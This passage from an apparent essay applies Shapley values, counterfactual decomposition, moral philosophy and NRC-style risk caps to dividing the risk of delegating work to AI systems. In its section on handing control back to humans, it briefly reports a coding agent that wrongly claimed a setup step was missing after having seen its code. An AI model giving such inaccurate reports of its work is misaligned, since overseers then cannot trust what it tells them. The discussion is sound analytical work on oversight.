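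Blaming steps for their position alone is even worse. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) considers chains of AI agents that pass work to one another, and rejects the assumption that everything after the first error is invalid. That assumption would penalise later agents that try to repair the error. Historical increments at least avoid this, because a repair that lowers the risk gets a negative increment.

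### Averaging over the orders that could have happened

A compromise is to average only over the possible orders. Suppose the reserve staff also check the AI system's decisions until a second system takes over the checks. The organisation then cannot let the staff go before B, which leaves only three orders to average over.

| Possible order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
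| A, B, C | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Faigle and Kern proposed this in 1992 as a Shapley value for games with precedence constraints, where some players must enter before others. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) brought a more general version into machine learning, in which an analyst may give the orders any weights that sum to one. Equal weights on all six orders produce the ordinary Shapley shares, and putting all the weight on the order that occurred produces the historical increments.

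All these rules keep full division, additivity and the zero share for a step that never matters, but they give up symmetry. Of the 6 points that require both A and B, the ordinary Shapley rule gives each step 3. Here A gets 4 and B gets 2, because A comes after B in two of the three possible orders.

Frye and colleagues give up symmetry to credit root causes. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and divided the model's accuracy among its inputs. Sex had a fairly small Shapley share. When they allowed only orders that put age, sex, race and native country before marital status, education and other later characteristics, sex had the largest share, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use the method for cancer prognosis,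 where genes influence the state of the disease but not the reverse. In one of their simulations, the genetic variable went from half as important as another variable to twice as important.

In both examples the earlier cause gains, but in the three-step organisation the restriction moves risk from B to the later step, C, because the steps interact differently. Sex and marital status partly carry the same information, so whichever enters first gets the credit for the overlap. When delegation steps make each other riskier, most of the risk goes to whichever enters last. An organisation that adopted this method to hold the originators of a programme responsible could find that it reduces their share.

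*Power Measures and Solutions for Games Under Precedence Constraints* (Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz, 2017) identifies another weakness: adding a step that carries no risk can change the shares of the other steps. Suppose the organisation has taken only A and B, which together carry 9 points and have shares of 5 and 4. It then lets an AI system write the canteen menu, which for some technical reason it can do only after B. The possible orders are A, B, menu; B, A, menu; and B, menu, A. The menu adds nothing in any of them, but B now comes before A in two orders out of three instead of one out of two, so A's share rises to 6 and B's falls to 3.

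Algaba and colleagues also object to giving a zero share to a step that adds no risk itself but makes a dangerous step possible. They would require a zero share only when neither the step nor anything that depends on it adds risk. Their alternative divides the risk from each interaction among the steps in proportion to their positions in the hierarchy, though somebody still has to choose how to measure position.

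B is a milder case of the same problem. It makes C possible, yet leaving out the impossible orders halves B's share, from 6 to 3. Another way to respect the constraint is to keep all six orders and correct the risk of combinations that could not exist. Without B, the organisation could not have let the staff go, so "A and C" would in practice have been A alone, with a risk of 2 points instead of 5. The shares of A, B and C are then 8, 7 and 3, and B's share includes much of the risk it made possible.

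Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply a similar approach to AI systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. To judge an action in a recorded run, they replace some of the actions and work out what would have followed. If a later situation matches the record, they keep the recorded action, and otherwise they draw a new one from the system's usual behaviour. They can keep every order and the symmetry condition, because the orders serve only for averaging and time enters through how later actions respond. In one test, the first action led either to a branch where the last action determined the reward or to a branch where a coin toss did. Their method gave no credit to the last action in the coin-toss branch, and it gave the first action more credit when it led to the branch that required skill. None of the established methods they compared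 it with got both right.

*HiveMind* (2025), a system for improving teams of AI agents, instead gives a value of zero to any combination of agents that cannot produce an output. For seven agents, this cuts the number of combinations to evaluate from 128 to 49. Zero makes sense for a missing output but not for a risk, because the AI system that runs the operation still carries its 2 points even if the organisation cannot yet dismiss its staff.

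| Treatment of the rule that C cannot come before B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Leave out the impossible orders | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Keep all orders, count "A and C" as A alone | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Keep all orders, count "A and C" as no risk | 7.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 |

B's share ranges from 3 to 7.7 in this example, even though everyone agrees on what could have happened. If we exclude the last row, we must still choose between holding C responsible for the risk it added after B and holding B responsible for making C possible.

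Leaving out impossible orders makes large calculations easier. Twenty steps in two separate chains of ten, each with a fixed order, allow only 121 combinations instead of more than a million. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, prove that for some simple prediction models the asymmetric shares can be computed exactly and quickly, while no fast method is likely to exist for the ordinary shares. For more complicated constraints, they sample possible orders at random.

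### Delegation that grows by degrees

So far we have treated each step as happening all at once, but organisations often delegate gradually. Shapley and the game theorist Robert Aumann developed the Aumann-Shapley method for games with very many tiny players. Applied to delegation, it follows a path from no delegation to full delegation and assigns each step the risk that its own small increases add along the way.

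The method needs a risk for partial delegation, which the table of eight combinations does not contain. One way to supply it is to treat each step as taken with some probability, independently of the others. If the probabilities of A, B and C are a, b and c, the expected risk is

V(a, b, c) = 2a + b + 6ab + 3ac + 6abc.

Each term is one of the five sources of risk, multiplied by the chance that all the steps it needs are present. A small increase in a raises the risk at the rate 2 + 6b + 3c + 6bc. If all three probabilities rise together, and t is their common level, this rate is 2 + 9t + 6t². It starts at 2, A's first-in contribution, and ends at 17, its last-in contribution. Adding up the small increases from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

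A: ∫ (2 + 9t + 6t²) dt = 2 + 4.5 + 2 = 8.5  
B: ∫ (1 + 6t + 6t²) dt = 1 + 3 + 2 = 6  
C: ∫ (3t + 6t²) dt = 1.5 + 2 = 3.5.

These are the Shapley shares. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, credit the general result to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. The result depends on all the probabilities growing at the same rate. Suppose instead that C's probability is t² while A's and B's are t. When A and B are half complete, C is only a quarter complete, so more of its growth comes when A and B are already well advanced.

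| How the probabilities grow | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the same rate | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| C lags behind A and B | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| C starts only when A and B are complete | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Sun and Sundararajan show that for risks of this form, every path gives the same shares as some weighted average of orders. The path on which C lags is equivalent to putting C last half the time, in the middle a third of the time and first a sixth of the time. Choosing growth rates therefore amounts to choosing weights for the orders, and it needs the same justification. An organisation that has kept good records could use the path it followed, which would have the same advantages and drawbacks as using historical increments.

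Real partial delegation may not behave like a probability. If b is the share of checks that an AI system performs, the remaining human checks might still catch most errors until only a few of those checks are left. The interaction of A with B could then grow like 6ab² instead of 6ab. It is still 6 points at full delegation, and all eight figures in the original table stay the same, but when the steps grow at equal rates, B now receives 4 of those points and A receives 2. The shares become 7.5, 7 and 3.5. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the Aumann-Shapley method and the average over all orders agree for every start and finish only if interactions grow in direct proportion to each step involved.

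Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, criticise equal splitting because it ignores whether a change activates an interaction early or benefits only after another change has made the interaction possible. Their method breaks each change into small stages, and on a set of German credit applications it altered the ranking of the inputs in 12.3 percent of cases. For changes that allow no intermediate value, they use a weighted mixture of "before" and "after", much like the probabilities above. If every change in an interaction is of that kind, the method gives the same result as equal splitting. Their objection therefore matters when people hand over checks in stages, but not when a single signature grants an AI system a power.

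### What one decision does through later ones

All these rules divide a total among several steps. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) instead start with one action in a recorded sequence and divide its effect according to how that effect reached the outcome. Someone must first identify that action, which can be hard in a long run by an AI agent.

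Their method compares three versions of events:

- The recorded run, with the original action.
- A changed run, with a different action and everything that would have followed from it, under the same luck as far as possible.
- A mixed run, in which later agents behave as they would have after the different action, but the environment develops as if the action had stayed the same.

The action's total effect is the difference between the changed run and the recorded run. It is always the sum of two parts. The part that passes through later agents is the difference between the mixed run and the recorded run, and the part that passes through the environment is the difference between the changed run and the mixed run. The method uses Shapley shares to divide the agents' part among them. It divides the environment's part among later states of the environment, according to how much knowing each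 state would reduce the uncertainty about that part.

One experiment used a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. In one failed case, the clinician had accepted a recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. Overriding it and giving drugs to raise blood pressure would have had an 82 percent chance of saving the patient. Later decisions by the clinician and the AI system accounted for 37.4 percentage points of this effect, and the patient's condition accounted for 44.6. Almost all of those 44.6 points came through the patient's state at step 13.

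Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such figures to adjust blame. The clinician could have been expected to foresee the effect on the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system would respond. Leaving out the part that passed through the AI system's later recommendations reduces the clinician's blame to 73.5 percent. The proposal leaves open who should answer for the rest, though the AI system's developer is one candidate.

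They also generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 points. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect of the clinician and the AI system, but the effects through each alone did not, with discrepancies of up to 95 percent. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI system more and overrode it less, and it reached zero under complete trust.

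In a second experiment, a language model directed two AI agents that collected and delivered objects on a grid. Triantafyllou and colleagues made one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one, first by changing the agent's action and then by changing the language model's instruction. Both changes had the same total effect. Part of the effect came through the environment when they changed the agent's action, but all of it came through the agent that obeyed when they changed the instruction, because the language model could not move anything itself. A manager who only gives instructions to an AI system is in a similar position, and would bear no responsibility under a rule that counted only direct effects on the environment.

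These results depend on assumptions about luck that records alone cannot confirm, since several models can fit the same observations and still give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Repeating the sepsis experiment with five other versions of one such assumption led to similar conclusions.

The division between agents and environment also depends on an order. The method changes the agents' behaviour first and the environment second, so any interaction between the two counts as an effect through the environment. The order greatly affects how the 11.6 points that A was expected to add are divided. If the calculation changes the later decisions first, B and C follow with probability 0.6 while people still run the operation, which adds only 0.6 points and leaves 11 for A's direct effect. If it starts with A's direct effect, that accounts for 2 points and the later decisions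 for 9.6. A's manager could therefore report the direct effect as 95 percent or 17 percent of the total, using the same forecast and table of risks.

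## Judging whole plans and capping the total, with no shares

The forecast and the table of risks determine the total effect but not how to divide it, so A's manager can report 95 percent or 17 percent of the same effect. Anyone who accepts the table agrees that all three steps together carry 18 points of risk, and that A and B without C carry 9. A more radical answer to the question of shares is not to divide these totals at all.

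On this view, only a set of steps can be safe or unsafe. Two medicines may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. A doctor who knows this has to avoid prescribing both, but doesn't need to know how much of the danger to attribute to each. Similarly, suppose a board will accept at most 10 points of risk. Seven of the eight combinations in the table carry 9 points or less, and only the full set, at 18 points, exceeds the limit. The board may therefore take any two of the steps but not all three, and dividing the 18 points among the steps would not help it judge which plans are safe enough.

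### Acts that are wrong as part of a set

Parfit (1984) gave this view a moral form in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the chapter that contains the rescue missions. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. In one example, two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither made the victim worse off, given what the other did, but together they killed the victim. The view also covers acts whose separate effects are supposedly too small to notice, which Shrader-Frechette (1987) discusses in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*.

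Parfit argued against the belief that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that one act count. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, notes that Parfit's case rests mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harm. Petersson also argues that rejecting the belief does not commit anyone to a view about the worth of merely taking part.

P and Q, the two overlapping grants of authority over payments, have the same structure as the two shots. Neither approval made a difference given the other, but together they plainly made the organisation less safe.

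In the 1988 draft where he withdrew this argument, Parfit still accepted that a group can do worse than it could have done, but he separated that judgement from the question of what each member should do. Other people's acts are part of the circumstances when one person asks what to do, but the members' acts are not when the group asks what it should do. So each person can act rightly, by producing the best result available given what the others do, while all of them together act wrongly. Parfit thought practical advice could leave out the judgement about the group, because only individuals can make decisions or deserve blame.

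He pictured the possible outcomes as a landscape in which better results lie on higher ground. With P and Q both in force, the two managers are in a flat valley, where neither can get any higher by acting alone. If revoking a grant also lost the organisation something worth 1 point of risk, they would be on a low peak. A manager who revoked one grant alone would make the result 1 point worse, although revoking both would remove 10 points of risk for a loss of 2.

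Parfit believed that people can often get off a low peak without any special moral theory. If one outcome is clearly the best and everyone knows it, each person can expect the others to aim for it, and so aim for it too. Two managers who have both seen the figures for P and Q should be able to do this. It is harder when people favour different outcomes, or when someone has reason to think the others will stay where they are.

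The retraction weakens the claim that a manager did wrong simply by approving half of a dangerous pair. It hardly weakens the case for judging whole plans, because a board that considers A, B and C together does choose between whole plans. Parfit would reply that the board's decision is only its members' votes, combined by a rule. But separate departments have no such rule, so nobody votes on the full set.

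*Overdetermination and Obligation* objects to Parfit's original argument on different grounds, holding that the intentions of the people who act distinguish right from wrong in these cases. This view fits the case of the two gunmen better than that of the two managers, who probably wanted only to speed up the payments.

### When the next step is unlike the last

Another argument for looking at whole plans comes from the assessment of charities. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, agree that donations should go where they do the most good, but they object to an empirical premise behind the usual method, which they call "myopic marginalism". The premise is that a charity's benefits or harms vary continuously with the scale of its work. If it is true, a tiny difference in funding can't make a huge difference to the results, and evaluators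 can predict what the next dollar will achieve from what earlier dollars achieved.

Their simplest counterexample is a farmer with a field full of rocks that each take two people to lift. The first worker alone moves nothing, so a farmer who judged the second worker by the first one's results would never hire anybody.

More serious examples involve customs that persist because each family expects the others to follow them. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. The first families to abandon such a custom are worse off because their daughters find it harder to marry. The family that makes the minority large enough then seems to produce the entire benefit, so a charity working to end the custom would look like a waste of money until just before it succeeded.

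Delegation can mislead an assessor in the same way, with harms instead of benefits. If the organisation takes its steps in the order B, C, A, then B adds 1 point, C adds nothing and A adds 17. An assessor who predicted each increase from the previous one would be least worried just before A, the step that adds the most.

This argument challenges one way of estimating marginal contributions, not the idea itself. A board with the full table of risks would not be misled, but boards rarely have one. Côté and Steuwer accept the Shapley value as the right tool in principle for benefits that arrive in lumps, but calculating it requires knowing in advance how many families must abandon a custom before the rest follow. Lumps are easier to handle when their size is known. For example, a water treatment plant produces nothing until it is finished, but engineers can usually estimate what finishing it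 will cost.

One objection is that donors should keep to charities with proven results, because so many well-meant programmes fail. Côté and Steuwer cite research in which up to 75 percent of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit, but they answer that a test unable to detect lumpy benefits provides no evidence that a programme lacks them. They accept that a cautious donor may reasonably prefer the charity with better evidence, but deny that reason requires it. If every cautious donor made that choice every time, they argue, health and income would always be funded ahead of justice and liberty. They conclude that a donor may choose either kind of charity.

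Caution can make a donor miss a large benefit by avoiding uncertain projects, but it can protect a board from a large harm that comes all at once. A board may suffer such a harm if it carries on because the last few steps were harmless. If nobody knows where the tipping point is, the board has reason to stop well short of where it might be.

### How the NRC judges changes to a nuclear plant

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long limited a total risk that many small changes could raise. When a nuclear plant's owner wants to change something that its licence covers, it can support the request with a model of possible accidents. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), or Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the agency's staff assess such requests. Owners may use other methods if they can justify them. The guide dates from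 1998, and its third revision was still the newest listed in NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* when the agency last reviewed that list in February 2026.

The main measure is core-damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. A frequency of 10⁻⁴ means an average of one such accident in 10,000 reactor years.

| Change in core-damage frequency, per reactor year | How the NRC treats the request |
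|---|---|
| A decrease | It meets the guideline |
| An increase below 10⁻⁶ | The NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total |
| An increase of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | The NRC will consider it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| An increase above 10⁻⁵ | The NRC would not normally consider it |

A request must also meet a second set of limits, each ten times lower, on the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material.

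A hundred changes, each just below 10⁻⁶, could together add almost 10⁻⁴, the threshold for the whole plant, so the NRC expects owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes. Ideally, the accident model includes all earlier changes, so the owner measures each new one against the current plant. If the model leaves some out, the owner must report how each omitted change altered the risk and which equipment it affected. Owners whose figures approach the limits must also describe the trend and say whether they could achieve the same purpose with a smaller increase in risk. These requirements guard against a drifting baseline, although the NRC concedes that the combined effects of several changes are sometimes hard to model.

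An owner may also put several changes into one request. If any of them raises the risk, the owner must calculate what each one contributes and then judge the package as a whole. The NRC says an owner should not use a reduction in risk from a rare event, such as an earthquake, to offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely one, such as a ruptured steam generator tube. If the owner later alters one part of an approved package, it must check whether the rest is still acceptable.

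None of this requires assigning a share of the plant's risk to a particular pump or procedure. Owners sometimes rank equipment by its importance to safety, and may use importance scores to do so, but the NRC considers it more appropriate to recalculate the plant's risk with the proposed change.

The thresholds are indicative, and staff can consider other evidence. A change must also preserve adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, because accident models omit failures nobody has foreseen. According to the guide, these models also can't yet explicitly account for how an organisation's own performance affects the risk. This limitation would matter even more for AI delegation, where much of the danger comes from how people and AI systems work together.

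### A budget for the total risk

A limit on the total can also take the form of a risk budget, which each step uses up a little. Suppose an organisation takes n steps one after another. Let pₖ be the chance that step k causes the loss, given everything already in place and no loss so far. The organisation gets through the first step safely with probability 1 − p₁. It gets through the first two with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), because p₂ already assumes that the first step is in place and has done no harm. The total chance of a loss is therefore

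1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The first step causes the loss with probability p₁. The second can cause it only if the first has not, so it adds (1 − p₁)p₂, which is at most p₂. Each later step likewise adds at most its own pₖ, so the total risk is at most the sum of these probabilities. If the organisation stops before the sum exceeds 10 percent, the total risk can't exceed 10 percent either.

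In the three-step example, suppose the baseline risk is zero and the steps come in the order A, B, C. Step A has a 2 percent chance of causing the loss. B adds 7 percentage points, all from the 98 percent of cases where A has not caused the loss, so its conditional chance is 7/98, or about 7.1 percent. C adds 9 points from the remaining 91 percent of cases, so its conditional chance is 9/91, or about 9.9 percent. These three figures sum to 19.0 percent, slightly more than the true total of 18 percent.

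The bound holds however the steps interact, because each pₖ depends on the history. If an error by the AI system becomes permanent only because the reserve staff have gone, that loss counts towards C. For P and Q, the chance is 10 percent for whichever comes first and zero for the other. The bound still holds if the organisation chooses its later steps according to how the earlier ones went, as long as it stays within the budget whatever happens.

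When the risks are small, adding them up overstates the total only slightly, so little of the budget is wasted. Ten independent steps with a 1 percent risk each count as 10 percent against the budget, and the true risk is 9.6 percent. If each step has a 10 percent risk, the ten count as 100 percent, and the true risk is about 65 percent.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and each estimate must cover the whole time the step is in force. If an arrangement carries some risk every year, counting only the first year's risk against the budget leaves out most of the danger. The organisation must also still estimate how dangerous the next step would be in its present situation, which an unknown tipping point makes hard. But, as with historical increments, it needs only one estimate for each step.

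### Who bears the burden of a 10-point cap

Suppose the board sets a cap of 10 points and considers each step when a department proposes it. In the order A, B, C, the risk rises to 2 after A and 9 after B. C would take it to 18, so the board refuses C. In the order C, B, A, the risk is zero after C and 1 after B. A would take it to 18, so the board refuses A.

| Steps already taken, in either order | Risk | Step refused |
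|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | C |
| A and C | 5 | B |
| B and C | 1 | A |

The total never exceeds the cap, but whoever acts last bears the whole burden of staying under it. The staffing department can dismiss the reserve staff without using any of the budget if it acts first, but it isn't allowed to dismiss them at all if it acts third. Every department therefore has a reason to act before the others.

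The cap can also leave the organisation with a poor plan. Once the board has approved C and B, the organisation has no reserve staff, and an AI system checks decisions that people still make. The cap then rules out A, which would hand over the operating decisions and may have been the main purpose of the programme. The board could use a package like those the NRC allows, approving A on condition that the organisation first rehires its reserve staff. That would leave A and B in place, at 9 points, but it works only if the organisation can still find people who know how to do the job. It would be better to collect all the proposals first and then compare the value of the permitted sets.

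### Dividing the cap in advance

Another way to protect latecomers is to give everyone a separate budget at the start. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes this for the parts of a single AI system. CENTRY is a statistical method that uses a system's interactions with its surroundings to infer how much risk comes from its data, its hardware and its models. It can then restrict the part that seems to be causing problems, for instance by limiting the computing power available. The method requires some means of intervening in the system, but no access to its internal workings.

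Each of the three parts has its own risk budget, and the budgets add up to the total risk allowed. Banerjee and Raju distinguish two standards. The stricter one requires each part to stay within its own budget. The looser one requires only that the three risks add up to no more than the total, so one part can exceed its budget if the others stay far enough below theirs.

Suppose the organisation divides its 10 points in this way, giving 4 to A, 3 to B and 3 to C. If it takes only A and B, the total is 9, which meets the looser standard. But their Shapley shares are 5 and 4, so both steps exceed their own budgets. The stricter standard forbids this plan, even though it is within the cap, to keep room for C.

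This method caps the total but reintroduces shares. Banerjee and Raju treat system risk as only approximately the sum of its parts, and they let the procedure that sets the risk ratings assign the interactions to one part or another. Any risk missing from the sum must also fit within the total budget. In the three-step example, stand-alone risks of 2, 1 and 0 would fit easily within the three budgets, but the 15 points of interaction missing from their sum would exceed the 10-point cap.

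The guarantees that a system will stay within its budgets depend on accurate calibration and on interventions that work. CENTRY's users therefore still have to choose a rule for dividing interactions, and the formal results don't determine which one.

### Taking back control when incidents cluster

Under a cap, the board either allows or refuses each step. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) instead look for the best policy for passing control back and forth between a person and an AI system. They judge the policy by its results over a whole project and assign no part of the risk to any single handover.

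In their model, one incident makes further incidents more likely, and this effect fades with time. They distinguish false beliefs about a project from invalid actions, and either can lead to the other. In one real session, a coding agent tried to open a script in the wrong place and later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the code for that step. They assume that checking weakens the chain of incidents. While a person is in charge, that person also chooses how much effort to put into checking. The policy must balance the project's quality against human work, instability and handovers.

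Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help to predict new ones, using 163 recorded coding sessions and a separate set of 950 test runs in which AI agents worked under conflicting goals. In both sets, models that included the incident history predicted failures better than similar models without it. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, partly because their labels for the coding errors are provisional. The results support the idea that incidents cluster, but they don't show that human checking stops one incident from leading to another.

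The policies come from simulations. The learned policy scored better than leaving either the AI system or a person in charge throughout. How much human control it used depended strongly on how readily one incident led to another.

| Strength with which incidents trigger others, relative to the standard setting | Share of time under human control, starting with the AI in charge |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
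| 1 | 46.4% |
| 1.5 | 73.6% |

When the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard level, human time fell from 76.0 to 13.7 percent. A higher charge for each handover favoured whoever was in control at the start. The order of events therefore affects the outcome here too, even though the risk is not divided into shares.

In a risk budget, pₖ should therefore rise after an incident, even if the organisation has taken no new step. The model also depends on a person being able to return, which no switching policy could make possible after dismissing the reserve staff (C). Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees every incident promptly, and they exclude emergencies that need an immediate override.

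### When nobody controls the whole plan

The usual objection to judging whole plans is that nobody is in a position to choose them. A cap works only if somebody knows the running total and can refuse the next step. A board can do this within its own organisation. The NRC can do it for a nuclear plant because the owner needs permission for the change, but the thresholds apply to each plant separately. Nobody can do it for the gradual disempowerment described earlier, which involves firms and governments in many countries.

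Some philosophers answer that people can have obligations as a group, or that they should pool their resources and choose together. Côté and Steuwer discuss both ideas in connection with charity. They reply that neither helps when nobody knows where the tipping point is, because a group that could act as one would still have to find it.

Without a common authority, each participant can only do what is best given what the others are likely to do, as Parfit came to recommend. For one of ten companies that each add a point of risk a month, this may well mean carrying on, and the total will soon pass any limit. It would still be useful to know that the ten together are creating a risk that none of them would accept, because this gives them a reason to negotiate a common cap and gives a government a reason to impose one.

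Companies that share a cap would still have to decide who may use the permitted risk. If ten companies share a cap of 10 points and each may add 1, they have adopted equal shares. If they let the quickest companies use up the cap, the slowest bears the burden of staying under it. In either case, they must also agree whose allowance to count a risk against when it arises only from two companies' systems acting together.

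## Whether a share tells a decision-maker what to do

Suppose a single board decides on every step, knows v(S) for every combination of steps and cares only about the result. It has nobody to bargain with or motivate, and nothing left to measure. Even this board cannot tell from a step's share what would happen if it cancelled the step.

### Equal shares with different effects

Each row of this table describes two steps that carry 10 points of risk together.

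| How the two steps combine | Risk of either alone | Shapley share of each | Risk removed by cancelling one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, so their risks add up | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful only together | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Either one enough for the whole harm | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The shares are 5 and 5 in every row, but cancelling one step removes half the risk, all of it or none of it, depending on the row. A board that saw only the shares could not tell which to expect.

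The averaging causes this. If each step carries s points alone, it adds s when it comes first and 10 − s when it comes second, so its average is 5 whatever s is. Cancelling one step removes 10 − s points, so the board needs to know s, but the share doesn't depend on it.

Steps with unequal shares have the same problem. The right-hand column below describes a second organisation, whose steps mostly duplicate each other.

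| Steps taken | Risk in the running example | Risk in the second organisation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18 |
| B | 1 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 8 |
| A and B | 9 | 18 |
| A and C | 5 | 18 |
| B and C | 1 | 18 |
| A, B and C | 18 | 18 |

Both organisations have Shapley shares of 8.5, 6 and 3.5. In the running example, cancelling A, B or C alone removes 17, 13 or 9 points respectively, but in the second organisation cancelling any one of them removes nothing.

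The three shares summarise seven separate risks, so some information is inevitably lost. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe this loss for n contributors. The Shapley formula turns 2ⁿ − 1 figures into n shares, so the figures can change in 2ⁿ − n − 1 independent ways without changing any share, which is 4 ways for three steps and 1,013 for ten.

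### An impossibility theorem for attributions

Machine learning researchers have studied this problem because they use shares to explain what models do. A feature attribution method assigns each input of a model, such as a loan applicant's income, a share of the model's output. People use these shares to predict what would happen if an input changed, such as whether a higher income would help the applicant get the loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods cannot reliably support such predictions.

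The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares sum to the difference between the model's output for the case in question and its average output over a set of baseline cases. Completeness is another name for full division. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley shares, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effects of small changes along a path, as the Aumann-Shapley method does.

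There are also two assumptions about the model and its inputs:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and some baseline cases lie outside the range of values that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any way the user wants to test near the present value, and follow simple piecewise linear patterns elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

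Suppose a user sees only the attribution and wants to tell whether a higher credit score helps or hurts in a given model. By the theorem, the user's lowest success rate on any model where it helps, plus their lowest on any model where it hurts, cannot exceed 100 percent. Tossing a coin already reaches that total, with a 50 percent success rate on each kind of model.

The proof uses models that depend on only one input, so by linearity we can ignore the others. Completeness then fixes the attribution as the output at the present value minus the average output over the baseline. We can make the output rise, fall or stay flat near the present value, then adjust it farther away to get any average we want. If a rising model and a falling model both have an output of 0.5 at the present value and an average of 0.3 over the baseline, the attribution is 0.2 for both.

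Because a worst-case theorem might depend on unusual models that nobody would train, Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a very simple family of curves. They showed that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of these curves. They then tested neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (wines, credit applications, chess endings, proteins and abalone) and three of images. The classifiers were accurate, with average test scores between 80 and 100 percent.

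For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test cases. They varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range in each direction and recorded the network's actual output. They then tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the input, meaning that it varied more than in 80 percent of comparable tests. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only a model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

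Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and seeing how the output changes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether a 5 percent change in ten inputs can change the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 trials would detect such sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms. For a single input, their formula gives a 92 percent chance of detection after five trials. A board can do the equivalent by estimating the risk with and without the step.

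### From model inputs to delegation steps

The theorem does not directly cover steps that are either taken or not. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values, but a step has only two, so there are no values farther away to adjust. If an organisation considers only one step, that step's share is exactly the risk that cancelling it would remove. The theorem is more relevant when work can be delegated by degrees. A share calculated by comparing no AI checking with full AI checking need not show what would happen if people took back a tenth of the checks.

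The problem returns with two or more whole steps because the risks of other combinations can vary. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a counterpart for sets of training data, where each item's share measures its contribution to a model's accuracy. For any list of shares and any two different sets of items, neither of them empty or full, one value function with those shares ranks the first set at least as high as the second, and another with the same shares ranks it lower. So no method of comparing two such sets from the shares alone can guarantee better results than guessing.

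In their example, three clients supply data for a shared model that must handle cases from three sources. If each client has data from a different source, any two clients together cover two thirds of the cases. In a second situation, clients 1 and 2 both have data from the same two sources, and client 3 has data from the third. Clients 1 and 2 together still cover two thirds of the cases, but clients 1 and 3 cover all of them. Each client's share is one third in both situations.

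The proof allows values of any size, but a risk must lie between 0 and 100 percent, and perhaps no step ever lowers the risk. The shares still fail under these two limits, since the second organisation above satisfies both.

A decision-maker can learn more from a share if they know more about how the steps combine. Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions that were possible before (*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, 2025). SHAP fails even this weak test for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can produce any finite set of predictions at other inputs without changing the shares. It passes for trees of limited depth and for functions on a fixed grid, which are the closest case to a table of steps taken or not taken. Even from the shares of 5 and 5, a decision-maker can learn that the two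 steps carry the same risk alone, but not what cancelling one would do.

A board can set more useful limits on how much risk cancelling a step would remove if it knows that no single-step risk and no interaction is negative. A step's Shapley share includes only part of each interaction involving that step, while cancelling the step removes the whole interaction. Cancelling a step therefore removes at least its share and, with n steps, at most n times its share. For C in the running example, the range is 3.5 to 10.5 points, and the true figure is 9. Such a range may be enough to justify a cheap repair, but it is too wide for a close decision.

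### Six ways to choose among three steps

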